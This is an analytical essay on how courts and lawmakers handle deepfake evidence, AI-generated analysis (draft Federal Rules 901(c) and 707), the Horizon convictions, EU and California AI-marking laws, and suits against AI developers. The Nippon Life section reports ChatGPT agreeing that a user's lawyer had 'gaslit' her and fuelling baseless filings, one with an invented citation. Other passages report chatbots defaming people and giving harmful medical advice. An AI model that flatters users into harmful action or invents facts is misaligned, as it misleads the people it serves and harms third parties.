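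Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, proposed that judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic. She told Law360 that the committee had dismissed the idea "out of hand" and that its decision to wait would leave judges without the tools they need for at least three to five years (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). She has since sent the committee a revised proposal that tries to limit the burden on litigants (Delfino, 2025), and she persuaded it to refer to "generative" AI.

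Wang, Cerrone and Sevier challenge an assumption shared by all these proposals, that the people who decide authenticity can tell real from synthetic media, or at least know when they can't. According to Legal Theory Blog, they argue that the federal rules rest on this assumption without stating it. Legal training gave no advantage in their experiment, so moving the decision from jury to judge, as Delfino first proposed, would help only if judges demand files and records.

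Ed Cheng, another law professor, sees no need for a new rule. He expects jurors to trust recordings less as fakes become common, and to rely more on the witness who presents them. Eyewitnesses are less reliable than most people think, yet courts already let jurors judge their testimony with the help of cross-examination and experts.

Capra replies that many fakes could fool jurors before their expectations adjust, and that a general loss of trust wouldn't help them distinguish a real video from a fake one. The second point is stronger. A person with a genuine recording of a threat would have to persuade jurors who had learned to doubt everyone's recordings, so hers would lose much of its value through no fault of her own.

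### The committee's reply to the liar's dividend

The same loss of trust creates the liar's dividend. The draft limits that dividend before trial, because an accusation without evidence doesn't oblige the proponent to do anything. But the draft doesn't directly stop a lawyer from telling jurors that nobody can believe a video any more.

The committee answers that judges can already stop this. Under Rule 403, they can exclude evidence that would mainly confuse or prejudice the jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court relied on that rule to uphold the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages. Nobody had connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. Judges can also control what lawyers argue. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York federal judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence lawyers had suggested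 without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

These powers work only if judges use them. The *Martinez* judge expressly left the defendant free to argue fabrication to the jury, and Amyda argued at his trial, without offering any evidence, that the video was fake. Judges may be especially reluctant to restrict a criminal defendant, who doesn't have to prove anything and may say that the prosecution hasn't ruled out a fake. Even if a judge stops a lawyer from making the argument, jurors who have seen deepfakes online may still doubt the recording. It is probably more effective for proponents to present the history of an important recording even when nobody has formally challenged it.

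### *Mendones* and the limits of punishment

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), the California housing case, the plaintiffs made it easier for Judge Kolakowski to notice a deepfake of a witness. They had also submitted a genuine video of the same woman, so the judge could compare the woman's accent, pauses and gestures. In the fakes, the woman spoke in a monotone and her mouth didn't match her words. File data indicated that an iPhone 6 had recorded one of the videos, although the plaintiffs' account depended on features that first appeared on the iPhone 15. The plaintiffs had also put a man in colour into a black-and-white doorbell picture.

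Kolakowski ended the lawsuit as a punishment, partly to deter others. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate them.

The threat of losing a lawsuit, like fines for fabricated citations, deters only people who think they might be caught. Capra called the video one of the worst deepfakes ever, and a more careful forger may not expect to be caught.

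Capra also thinks Rule 901(c) would have helped with the other suspicious exhibits, because the plaintiffs would have had to prove them genuine after an adequate challenge. But the draft applies only when "a party" challenges an item, so a judge who becomes suspicious when neither side has objected would still have to decide for herself what to demand. Adding a sentence that lets judges start the inquiry would fix this, and would help most when the opponent has no lawyer.

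### Louisiana and Canada

Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it, even if no one has challenged it. A lawyer for the mother in the custody example might have to look at the message on her phone and ask how it got there, which takes minutes and could expose a crude fake. Reasonable diligence presumably doesn't mean hiring an expert for every voicemail, so the duty is much lighter than a rule requiring proof for every recording.

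Louisiana's law and the draft federal rule could work well together, since the law makes the lawyer for the party offering a recording check it first, and the rule sets out what happens if doubts remain. The lawyer's duty is less effective when a client lies convincingly, and it doesn't apply to people without lawyers, such as the *Mendones* plaintiffs.

In October 2026, the lawyer Kyla Lee described new, non-binding guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council on how existing evidence law applies to synthetic media, in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*. Under the guidance, judges should decide claims of fakery from the rest of the evidence, neither accepting them just because the technology exists nor dismissing them automatically. One of the guidance's examples is *R. v. Medow* (2025), where an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but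 rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

The guidance leads to much the same result as the draft federal rule when a challenger has no evidence. It leaves more to the judge when the challenger has some, because it doesn't set a new standard of proof. Not setting one makes the guidance quick to issue and easy to update, but judges applying it may differ as widely as those in the American survey.

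Ontario is going further. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on November 3 that the province's draft civil rules, due that month, would cover deepfakes. Canadian lawyers interviewed for *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules* (Mach, 2026) predicted both more fakes in court and more accusations that real evidence is fake.

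## Who must show that an AI system's analysis is reliable enough for court?

A genuine recording can still mislead a court if the software that analyses it is wrong. In US federal courts, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert's method is reliable. If the party offers an AI system's conclusion without an expert, the rules don't clearly require it to show that the system is reliable. The committee behind draft Rule 901(c) has also proposed Rule 707, which would put that burden on the party offering the conclusion, but it hasn't decided whether courts need the rule.

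### The gap in Rule 702

Suppose an insurance company wants to use security footage of a crash to prove that a driver was speeding. If it calls an engineer to estimate the speed, Rule 702 applies. The company must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the engineer's specialised knowledge will help the jury, that she had enough data, that her methods are reliable, and that she applied them reliably to this crash. If she used an AI program, she has to justify relying on it. The driver's lawyer can then question her in front of the jury.

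Now suppose an office assistant uploads the footage to the same program, which prints "52 mph". The assistant can testify that he ran the program and got that result. Rule 702 doesn't cover him because it applies to witnesses who give expert opinions, and he gives none. The company could replace his testimony with a certificate under Rule 902(13), which would show that the printout came from the program but not that 52 is right. The hearsay rule probably doesn't help the driver either. It excludes many out-of-court statements because the opponent can't cross-examine the people who made them, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considers it poorly suited to programs, which can't be cross-examined at all.

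A judge who distrusts the printout might still rule that estimating speed takes specialised knowledge, so the assistant can't present the result. Or she might use her general control over how parties present evidence to require expert testimony. But another judge could admit the same printout and leave the driver to pay for an expert to challenge it.

### The accuracy test courts already have

Under the existing Rule 901(b)(9), a proponent can authenticate an item by describing the "process or system" that produced it and showing that the system "produces an accurate result". Because this provision is part of the authentication rule, the proponent needs only enough evidence of accuracy for a reasonable juror to accept, even though the provision sounds like a test of reliability. Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal it for that reason. Capra, the committee's reporter, agrees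 that it is in the wrong place but worries that courts need it for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, examined how courts use the rule. A search of the two main legal databases for federal opinions from January 2020 to April 1, 2026 found only 19 that met the study's criteria, 12 in civil cases and seven in criminal ones. Almost all concerned phones, computers, GPS trackers and similar electronics, and none involved a scale or a blood pressure machine. The proponent relied on the rule in only two cases. In ten of the other 17, the court still found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible. Thirteen of the 19 opinions mentioned an alternative to the rule, testimony from a witness who knows what the item is.

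Courts also apply the accuracy test unevenly. In *United States v. Gafford* (2025), a federal appeals court allowed location data from an Apple AirTag through a witness who had used it to track missing mail but didn't know how it worked. In *Magee v. Noe* (2023), a Mississippi judge rejected certificates for a UPS truck's movement data because they didn't address the system's accuracy. In *Loma Deli Grocery v. United States* (2021), a New York judge suggested that an algorithm's output would need an expert report but its input data would not.

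Only one of the 19 cases involved AI. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025), prosecutors in New York offered spreadsheets of encrypted messages that AI had allegedly helped to decrypt and organise. They supplied a certificate of authenticity, but the judge declined to admit the spreadsheets wholesale because the certificate did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. Capra notes that the judge arguably used an authentication rule to decide a question of reliability. The same mistake would help the driver in the speeding example, but another judge might not make it.

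Nineteen opinions are too few to show how often such evidence reaches court. The search could find only written opinions that cite the rule by number, and a judge rarely writes one when nobody objects. Scales and blood pressure machines may be absent because parties don't dispute them. The study is better evidence that judges who do consider accuracy have not settled on how much proof to demand.

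### How the proposed rule changed

The committee published its first version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025 and rewrote it in May 2026. Both versions apply when a party offers the output without an expert and Rule 702 would govern the same conclusion from a witness.

| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | "Machine-generated evidence" | "A product of artificial intelligence", with a definition |
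| Test | A reference to Rule 702(a)-(d) | The same four requirements, written out |
| Expert to prove reliability | Not mentioned | Ordinarily required, with other proof allowed "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | Only in the explanatory note | A condition of admission |
| Exemption | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |

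Replacing "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" removes faxes, emails and plain copies of a phone's contents from the rule. The committee's definition, borrowed from a 2020 statute, covers any machine-based system that can, for goals set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Read literally, that might include a thermostat. The requirement that the output be equivalent to expert testimony should exclude most such trivial cases, but lawyers could still argue at length about whether older forensic software counts.

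The hardest choice was when to require an expert. Capra gave the committee three options. Under the first, a proponent would always need an expert to persuade the judge that the output is reliable. Members preferred the second, which allows exceptions. The third would also have required an expert at trial, leaving little difference between Rule 707 and Rule 702.

Under the chosen version, the insurance company would normally need an expert to convince the judge, but the expert might not have to testify before the jury. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised on the rule from the beginning, reads the rule as allowing the expert to submit a written statement to the judge. The jury might then see "52 mph" with no witness for the driver to question about it. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, asks in its *Suggested Topics and Questions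 for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether the opponent can meaningfully test such evidence at trial. In its draft note, the committee suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume output is reliable just because a machine produced it. A warning is a weak substitute for cross-examination, and the driver may still have to hire an expert to explain to the jury what could have gone wrong.

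### What the judge would examine

The draft note lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether the inputs are good enough, including whether the training data represents the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to those of the case
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent can get access to it, for example through research licences
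- whether the opponent has learned as much about how and why the system works as they would have learned about a human expert's reasoning

Validation in conditions like those of the case can matter more than a good overall score. Suppose the speed program's developer tests it on 300 clips in which radar recorded the true speed, and every estimate is within 5 mph. If the clips are a fair sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the program makes larger errors less than about 1% of the time. But if the crash happened at night and only 20 of the clips were filmed at night, those 20 clips show only that the rate of such errors at night is probably below 14%. A proponent who reports only the overall result would make the program look far better tested for this crash than it is.

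The committee's example of the gap is a facial recognition match offered by someone who "pressed the button". The reliability of such a match also depends on the size of the search. If the system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, checking one suspect's photograph against one image from a robbery would rarely produce a false match, but searching a database of a million people would produce about ten. A judge therefore needs to know how the police used the system, and an operator who knows nothing about error rates might not think to mention it.

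Some AI systems reach results that nobody can explain. Under the draft note, judges would exclude their output in most cases, but a proponent could still get it admitted by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by producing studies that show a low error rate. This seems sensible, because people can't fully explain how they recognise a face either, and a well-tested system that nobody can explain may be safer to rely on than an untested one whose method is clear. But this approach makes the quality of the tests crucial, and the developer may control who can run them.

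The exception for other proof also affects the cost. In the earlier example, a $200,000 test spread over 10,000 cases cost $20 per case, while an expert cost $5,000. If judges accept good independent studies without an expert, the next party with a similar case can reuse them cheaply. If judges read "exceptional" to mean almost never, a driver with $4,000 of damage to her car can't afford to offer an estimate from even a thoroughly tested program. The committee could reduce this problem by letting judges rely on earlier rulings about the same version of a program used in similar conditions.

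### Who wanted the rule, and who didn't

The committee held two public hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by the February deadline. Three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Lawyers at the first hearing were sceptical, according to Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026).

Many objected that the August text was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that "machine-generated" covered everything from household appliances to mobile phones, most of which courts already accept as reliable based on testimony from ordinary witnesses. The New York City Bar Association wanted a rule but found the text unclear about computers, which can both record facts and draw conclusions from them. The May redraft largely deals with this complaint.

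The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, supported the aim but urged the committee to reject the text because it would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared that a rule for AI output offered without an expert would create a new way to admit it. The August version gave some reason for that fear, because a party could read it as making experts optional. Roth answers that judges can already admit an AI system's conclusions through an ordinary witness, with no reliability test. If she is right, the rule makes this evidence harder to admit, and the redraft makes it harder still by normally requiring an expert.

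In its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*, the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should meet the same standard. Others wanted a separate standard designed for machines. One submission, quoted in the January testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, argued that readers shouldn't have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that fit algorithms. Capra replied that a separate standard would subject the same program to two tests, depending on whether an expert presented it. The draft note's list of questions is probably the better solution, since it adapts the familiar test to machines without creating a second one.

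According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness at the second hearing asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over its training materials or source code if a case depended on ChatGPT's reliability. The redraft leaves that question open and puts the burden of showing reliability on the proponent, who may have no way to make a developer disclose anything.

### Does anyone offer AI analysis without an expert?

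The Justice Department would prefer no Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee in May that the problem of parties offering AI evidence without experts was still "anticipatory", and that judges can already demand an expert. She also objected that many common forensic tools combine AI with other technology, and that judges may disagree about which ones are well enough established to be exempt.

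Defence lawyers disagree. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, told the same meeting that defenders already see such evidence. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents, made with a tool from the company Cellebrite, may not need an expert. But if investigators feed that copy into an AI tool that identifies patterns or key contacts, she said, the tool is doing an expert's job. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar also said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases.

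Both sides have an interest in the answer, since prosecutors would often have to meet the new burden and defenders would benefit from it. *Gogic* supports each side in part, because prosecutors offered AI-assisted evidence with only a certificate and the judge stopped them under the existing rules. The lack of other published rulings doesn't prove much, because most federal defendants plead guilty, and one who does so after seeing an AI-generated chart of his contacts never gets a ruling on it. The committee could learn more by asking prosecutors and defenders to list the analytical tools used in a random sample of cases, including those that ended in guilty pleas.

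Requiring notice of AI use would help in the meantime, because an opponent can't challenge AI analysis without knowing that AI produced it. Giving notice takes the proponent almost no effort, and courts could require it even if they never adopt the rest of the rule.

### Where the rule stands, and the change to Rule 104(a)

On May 7, 2026, the committee unanimously agreed to keep studying the redraft instead of publishing it. In June its parent body also left the rule for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The committee planned to consider it alongside draft Rule 901(c) at the October meeting. In November, Law360 reported that officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules project, which suggests that neither draft will advance soon. The committee changed the text so much that it would have to publish the rule for comment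 again, so the earliest it could take effect is December 2029.

A more modest proposal, to amend Rule 104(a), is moving faster. The rule makes the judge decide whether evidence is admissible but doesn't specify a standard of proof. The Supreme Court set that standard at more likely than not in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), but some courts and lawyers have overlooked it. The amendment would add a sentence requiring the party offering the evidence to show that any fact on which admissibility depends is more likely than not true, unless another rule sets a different standard. The committee approved it unanimously, and the public can comment until February 15, 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment*.

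The new sentence would address the lack of a standard of proof in the August draft of Rule 707, which one commenter noticed. That draft referred to the four requirements in Rule 702, but the "more likely than not" standard appears in Rule 702's opening words. The redraft provides only that the proponent "must establish" the four requirements, so it would rely on Rule 104(a) for that standard.

But the amendment alone wouldn't close the gap. It specifies who must prove the facts that make evidence admissible, and to what standard, but not which facts those are. If a judge decided that Rule 702 didn't apply to the "52 mph" printout, the insurance company still wouldn't have to prove that the program is reliable. The amendment also wouldn't raise the standard for authentication, because Rule 901 sets its own, lower standard.

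### England's presumption and the Horizon convictions

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, thought this requirement impractical for complex systems, and Parliament repealed it. Criminal courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, so a defendant who disputed a computer record had to find evidence of a fault.

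At about the same time, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system that the technology company Fujitsu ran for it. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the missing money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. More than 900 people were convicted, including those in cases brought by other prosecutors.

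In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate or disclose problems with Horizon and had in effect made defendants prove that no money was missing. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions in 2024.

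In principle, defendants needed only some evidence of a fault to rebut the presumption, and the prosecution then had to prove that the system was reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs, and a subpostmaster saw only a total that didn't match the cash in the drawer. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, had an expert at her trial in 2010, but her lawyers had struggled to get the records he needed to look for a fault. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

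A system can also work well nearly everywhere and still be wrong in most of the cases that reach court. Suppose there are 12,000 branches, software faults cause a false shortfall in one in a thousand each year, and ten subpostmasters steal. Investigators would find 22 shortfalls, and 12 of them would be false. A witness could truthfully testify that the system was right in 99.9% of branches, and jurors might take that as near proof of guilt. They need to know how often a shortfall like the one in their case is caused by a software fault.

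The presumption contributed to the convictions but probably wasn't the main cause. The Post Office withheld information that it had a duty to disclose, and many defendants pleaded guilty because they saw no way to disprove the figures. The pre-2000 rule might not have saved them. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony as enough to show that a shop's computerised tills were working. Placing the burden on the proponent does little if a user's assurance is enough to meet it. Accepting a certificate, or the word of the person who ran the system, as proof that an AI system is reliable has the same weakness. The burden has to come with access to error records and tests of the system.

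The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice began a call for evidence on changing it. The ministry wanted to keep routine material such as text messages and breath-test readings outside any new rule, for much the same reason that the American committee dropped "machine-generated". But a rule limited to AI would not cover Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software that made no predictions. The redraft of Rule 707 probably wouldn't cover it either, though the broader August version might have. American courts also admit routine business records unless the opponent shows that they are untrustworthy, so an American subpostmaster would face a similar burden. The Texas Law Review essay recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now because the rule's accuracy test, though misplaced, may be the only check on the reliability of computer evidence made without AI.

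## Should the makers of AI systems carry part of the cost?

Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that subpostmasters needed to prove a fault. AI developers are in a similar position, because they know how their systems perform in tests, can keep logs of what the systems produce, and can fix an error before anyone relies on it. That is a good reason to give them part of the verification work. But the main duty lawmakers have given them so far is only to mark AI output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, which doesn't show whether the output is true.

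### What a developer can do once for everyone

Reducing errors would probably save the most work. In the earlier example, a brief with twenty citations had a 20% chance of containing a fabrication, and the average loss if nobody checked it was $1,300. If the developer cut the error rate per citation by three quarters, the chance of a fabrication would fall to about 5% and the average loss to about $350. If lawyers filed 10,000 such briefs a year without checking them, the improvement would save about $9.5 million annually. A $600 check by hand would then cost more than the loss it prevents, but a $2 automated search would still be worthwhile.

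Developers have some control over error rates, since leading models differ widely in how often they guess. But most of the harm from an invented case falls on opponents and judges, who aren't the developer's customers, so the developer has less reason to prevent it than society would want.

Developers can also reduce the work of verification by marking or logging what their systems generate. Marking every recording costs almost nothing per item, and an opponent who doubts a recording can then run a quick check before paying for an analyst. A log, like the one Hany Farid proposed for images, might show whether a developer's system produced a particular voice message.

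### Objections to a duty on developers

A forger can avoid marks by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own computer. The model's developer never sees the output, so it can't keep a log. Marks added by a company's own service are also easy to lose.

A more basic problem is that a developer can't know how people will use the output. The same cloned audio is harmless in a dubbed film but may be a crime in a custody case. Lawmakers can demand more of developers when output is harmful in almost any use. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the developer has taken reasonable precautions. A similar ban on fake voicemails would have to cover voice cloning in general.

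Making developers pay for every error would also give users less reason to check. Developers are better placed to reduce errors across millions of answers, but a lawyer using the system knows which citations her argument depends on.

### Who must mark AI output, and since when

The European Union and California have both passed laws that require AI-generated content to be marked. California amended its AI Transparency Act in 2025 to delay the original duties and add new ones for other companies.

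| Law | Who has the duty | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Developers of chatbots and AI agents | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output in a form that software can read, and give people a way to detect the mark | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
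| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Businesses, public bodies and professionals that use such systems | Label deepfakes and some published text | August 2, 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Developers of image, audio and video generators with over a million monthly users | Add hidden marks, offer a visible label, and provide a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 |
| California, 2025 amendment | Large online platforms | Show users a file's provenance data, and not knowingly remove it | January 1, 2027 |
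| California, 2025 amendment | Websites that offer AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that don't add the marks | January 1, 2027 |
| California, 2025 amendment | Makers of phones, cameras and voice recorders | Offer to record the device and time in each file, and do so by default | January 1, 2028 |

EU lawmakers postponed only one part of Article 50, the marking duty for older systems, and that extension ended on December 2, 2026. Nobody has to retroactively mark output generated before August 2, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Since lawsuits often concern events from a year or more earlier, courts will be able to infer little from a missing mark for some time.

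A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new one, so a single violation that lasts a year costs about $1.8 million, a very small sum for a large developer. Neither law uses the fines to repay people who had to investigate a fake.

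#### The code of practice

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's marking and labelling duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission and a board of national representatives judged adequate in July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Under the code, developers should combine signed provenance data with an invisible watermark for most media, according to another law firm, Slaughter and May. Developers must usually offer detection free of charge. Logs are optional, although a court could learn more from them than from a mark.

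By November 18, 2026, 266 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed at least one section of the code. The European Commission's list of signatories does not include xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The law still applies to them if they offer AI systems in the EU, but they have to show that they comply in another way.

Detection is still inconvenient because someone looking for a watermark has to try each company's detector in turn, as IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out. If a lawyer spends five minutes on each of 20 detectors, the search costs $500. The code gives developers until February 2, 2027 to adopt a shared system that directs people to the right detector. IPTC also notes that no existing marking method meets all four of the Act's requirements, which are effectiveness, reliability, robustness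 and interoperability.

The Act requires these qualities only as far as technically feasible. A developer that uses the best available method may therefore have met its duty even if a forger removes the mark. Slaughter and May think it is unclear who would be liable if a deepfake then spread without the mark.

#### The gaps in Article 50

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 50, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. Under the guidelines, an open-source AI system must mark its output like any other, but a developer that releases only a model, without the software that turns it into a usable system, has no such duty. The first draft of the code required companies that released only models to add marks, but the final version only encourages them to. If a forger downloads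 a model and builds a voice cloner at home, the forger is the only person who might have a duty to mark its output.

California's rule for download sites may apply to some of these systems from 2027. It could make unmarked systems harder to find, but it can't stop people from removing the marking code after they download a compliant system.

The EU's labelling duty also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. One example in the guidelines is someone who makes deepfakes and shares them on social media. A parent who clones a voice for a custody hearing probably has no duty to label the recording either, and wouldn't label it even if she had to. The company whose system cloned the voice must still mark the recording.

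For published text on matters of public interest, the Act lets the publisher choose between checking and labelling. A newspaper may publish an AI-written article without a label if a competent person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must at least check the facts, and a second AI system can't do it alone. This division is sensible because readers get a warning when the publisher hasn't checked the text. The duty probably doesn't cover court briefs, since lawyers write them for a judge and an opponent, not to inform the public. A label also wouldn't correct the citations, which a judge needs to be right.

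### What marks could do in a custody case

Marks could be more useful for recordings, especially under draft Rule 901(c). Under the guidelines, developers must mark realistic speech in a particular person's voice, but they don't have to mark noise reduction or other ordinary clean-up. A mark on a voicemail would therefore be good evidence that somebody generated or substantially altered it. A father who found one could probably meet the draft rule's requirement for evidence of fabrication without hiring an analyst.

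In the earlier example, parents offered 1,000 voice messages, 100 of them fake. Opponents had enough evidence to challenge 60 of the fakes, and the court excluded 54. Suppose half of all fakes come from systems that add marks, and 60% of those marks survive. Opponents can then detect 30% of the fakes with a free check. If the check is equally likely to catch a fake whether or not opponents have other evidence, they can challenge 72 fakes, and the court excludes about 65. Marks help more when opponents have little other evidence. If they could otherwise challenge only 20 fakes, marks would raise the number excluded from 18 to about 40.

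Those gains depend on forgers not knowing or caring about the marks. Some forgers are careless, as *Mendones* showed, but others will choose a system that adds no marks.

California's duty for phone and camera makers may eventually help courts more, because it helps honest people prove that their recordings are real. A tenant who films a leaking ceiling would automatically get a record of the device and time, without planning for a lawsuit. The record is useful only if it survives until the hearing, and people will keep using older phones for years after 2028.

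### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives developers a different reason to take care, because injured people can claim compensation from them. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free open-source software developed outside a business. EU countries must write the directive into their own laws, and it covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

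Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient too high a dose. She normally has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. The Directive helps her in two main ways:

- **Disclosure.** If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence, such as test results and error logs. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court must presume that the pump was defective.
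- **Presumption when proof is too hard.** If the evidence is so complex that she still faces excessive difficulty, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court must then presume it, and the manufacturer can try to prove otherwise.

The Directive deals with compensation for harm, so a court won't presume under it that a recording is fake or that a citation is wrong. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. An opponent who spends ten hours disproving invented cases has no claim under it, because she has lost only money and the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

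Courts could still adapt the disclosure rule for evidence. If a party offers an AI system's analysis and the developer refuses to release the system's error records, a judge could presume that the analysis is unreliable. The party might be unable to make the developer cooperate, but it could choose a different product next time, which would give developers a reason to release their records. A similar presumption might have helped the subpostmasters.

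The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have gone further. It applied to claims under national fault-based liability laws, some of which cover financial losses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

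### Nippon Life's suit over court filings

Nippon Life's American company, an insurer, is suing OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois to make the developer pay for an opponent's court filings (Daniel Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

According to Nippon, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her that the settlement agreement ruled that out. She gave his messages to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT's answer was yes, so she dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to continue pursuing the claim. Nippon counts two lawsuits and more than 60 filings, and says the filings contained one fabricated citation and baseless accusations against one of its lawyers.

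Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that ChatGPT predicts text and can't have the knowledge or intent that the first two claims require. Nippon replies that OpenAI is responsible for its own product, and alleges that the company knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026.

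Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because the company also praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice. That criticism isn't entirely fair, since a legal handbook can help people without intending anything. OpenAI's own knowledge matters more, and general monitoring of chats doesn't show that anyone there knew about this settlement.

The licensing claim is a poor way to allocate the burden of verification. Giving legal advice without a licence is illegal even when the advice is good, so a developer could avoid liability only by having its system refuse to give any, not by making the system more accurate. The claim also fits poorly with the purpose of the licensing rule, which the Illinois Supreme Court described in 1841 as protecting litigants from unskilled representatives. Nippon was Dela Torre's opponent, not a client who received bad advice.

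A more accurate system would have saved Nippon only part of its costs. If a lawyer spent five hours on each of 60 filings at $300 an hour, the bill would be $90,000, and most of that would remain even if every citation had been real. ChatGPT's alleged encouragement of a hopeless case probably did more damage than its one invented citation. Developers can make their systems less likely to agree with users, but neither marking law requires it.

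### Defamation and injury suits

People falsely accused by chatbots have also sued developers, with little success so far in American courts. *Walters v. OpenAI* began after a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received the false answer that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and he found within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless or that he had suffered any loss.

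The ruling leaves most of the checking to the user. If a user takes the warnings seriously and catches the error, nobody suffers the kind of harm that defamation law compensates, and nobody pays the user for the time spent checking. A warning costs a developer almost nothing, so it shouldn't be a complete defence when a cheap improvement would have prevented the error.

Harm is easier to show when other people believe the output. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI search summary falsely said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River claims it lost customers as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its chatbot, but they settled in August 2025, so the case produced no ruling on who should have checked them.

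A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive would cover that kind of physical injury. But under its introductory text, information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information.

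### Which costs can move upstream?

Checking for invented citations is the part of the cost that makers can most reasonably be asked to carry. A company that sells an AI system for legal work knows that lawyers will put the output in briefs, so it can't say that the use was unforeseeable. The company can look up each case before showing it to the user, at about ten cents per citation if checking twenty costs $2. It could also check quotations from real cases against the opinions. Lawmakers or courts could reasonably expect these checks of specialist legal products, though not of every general chatbot.

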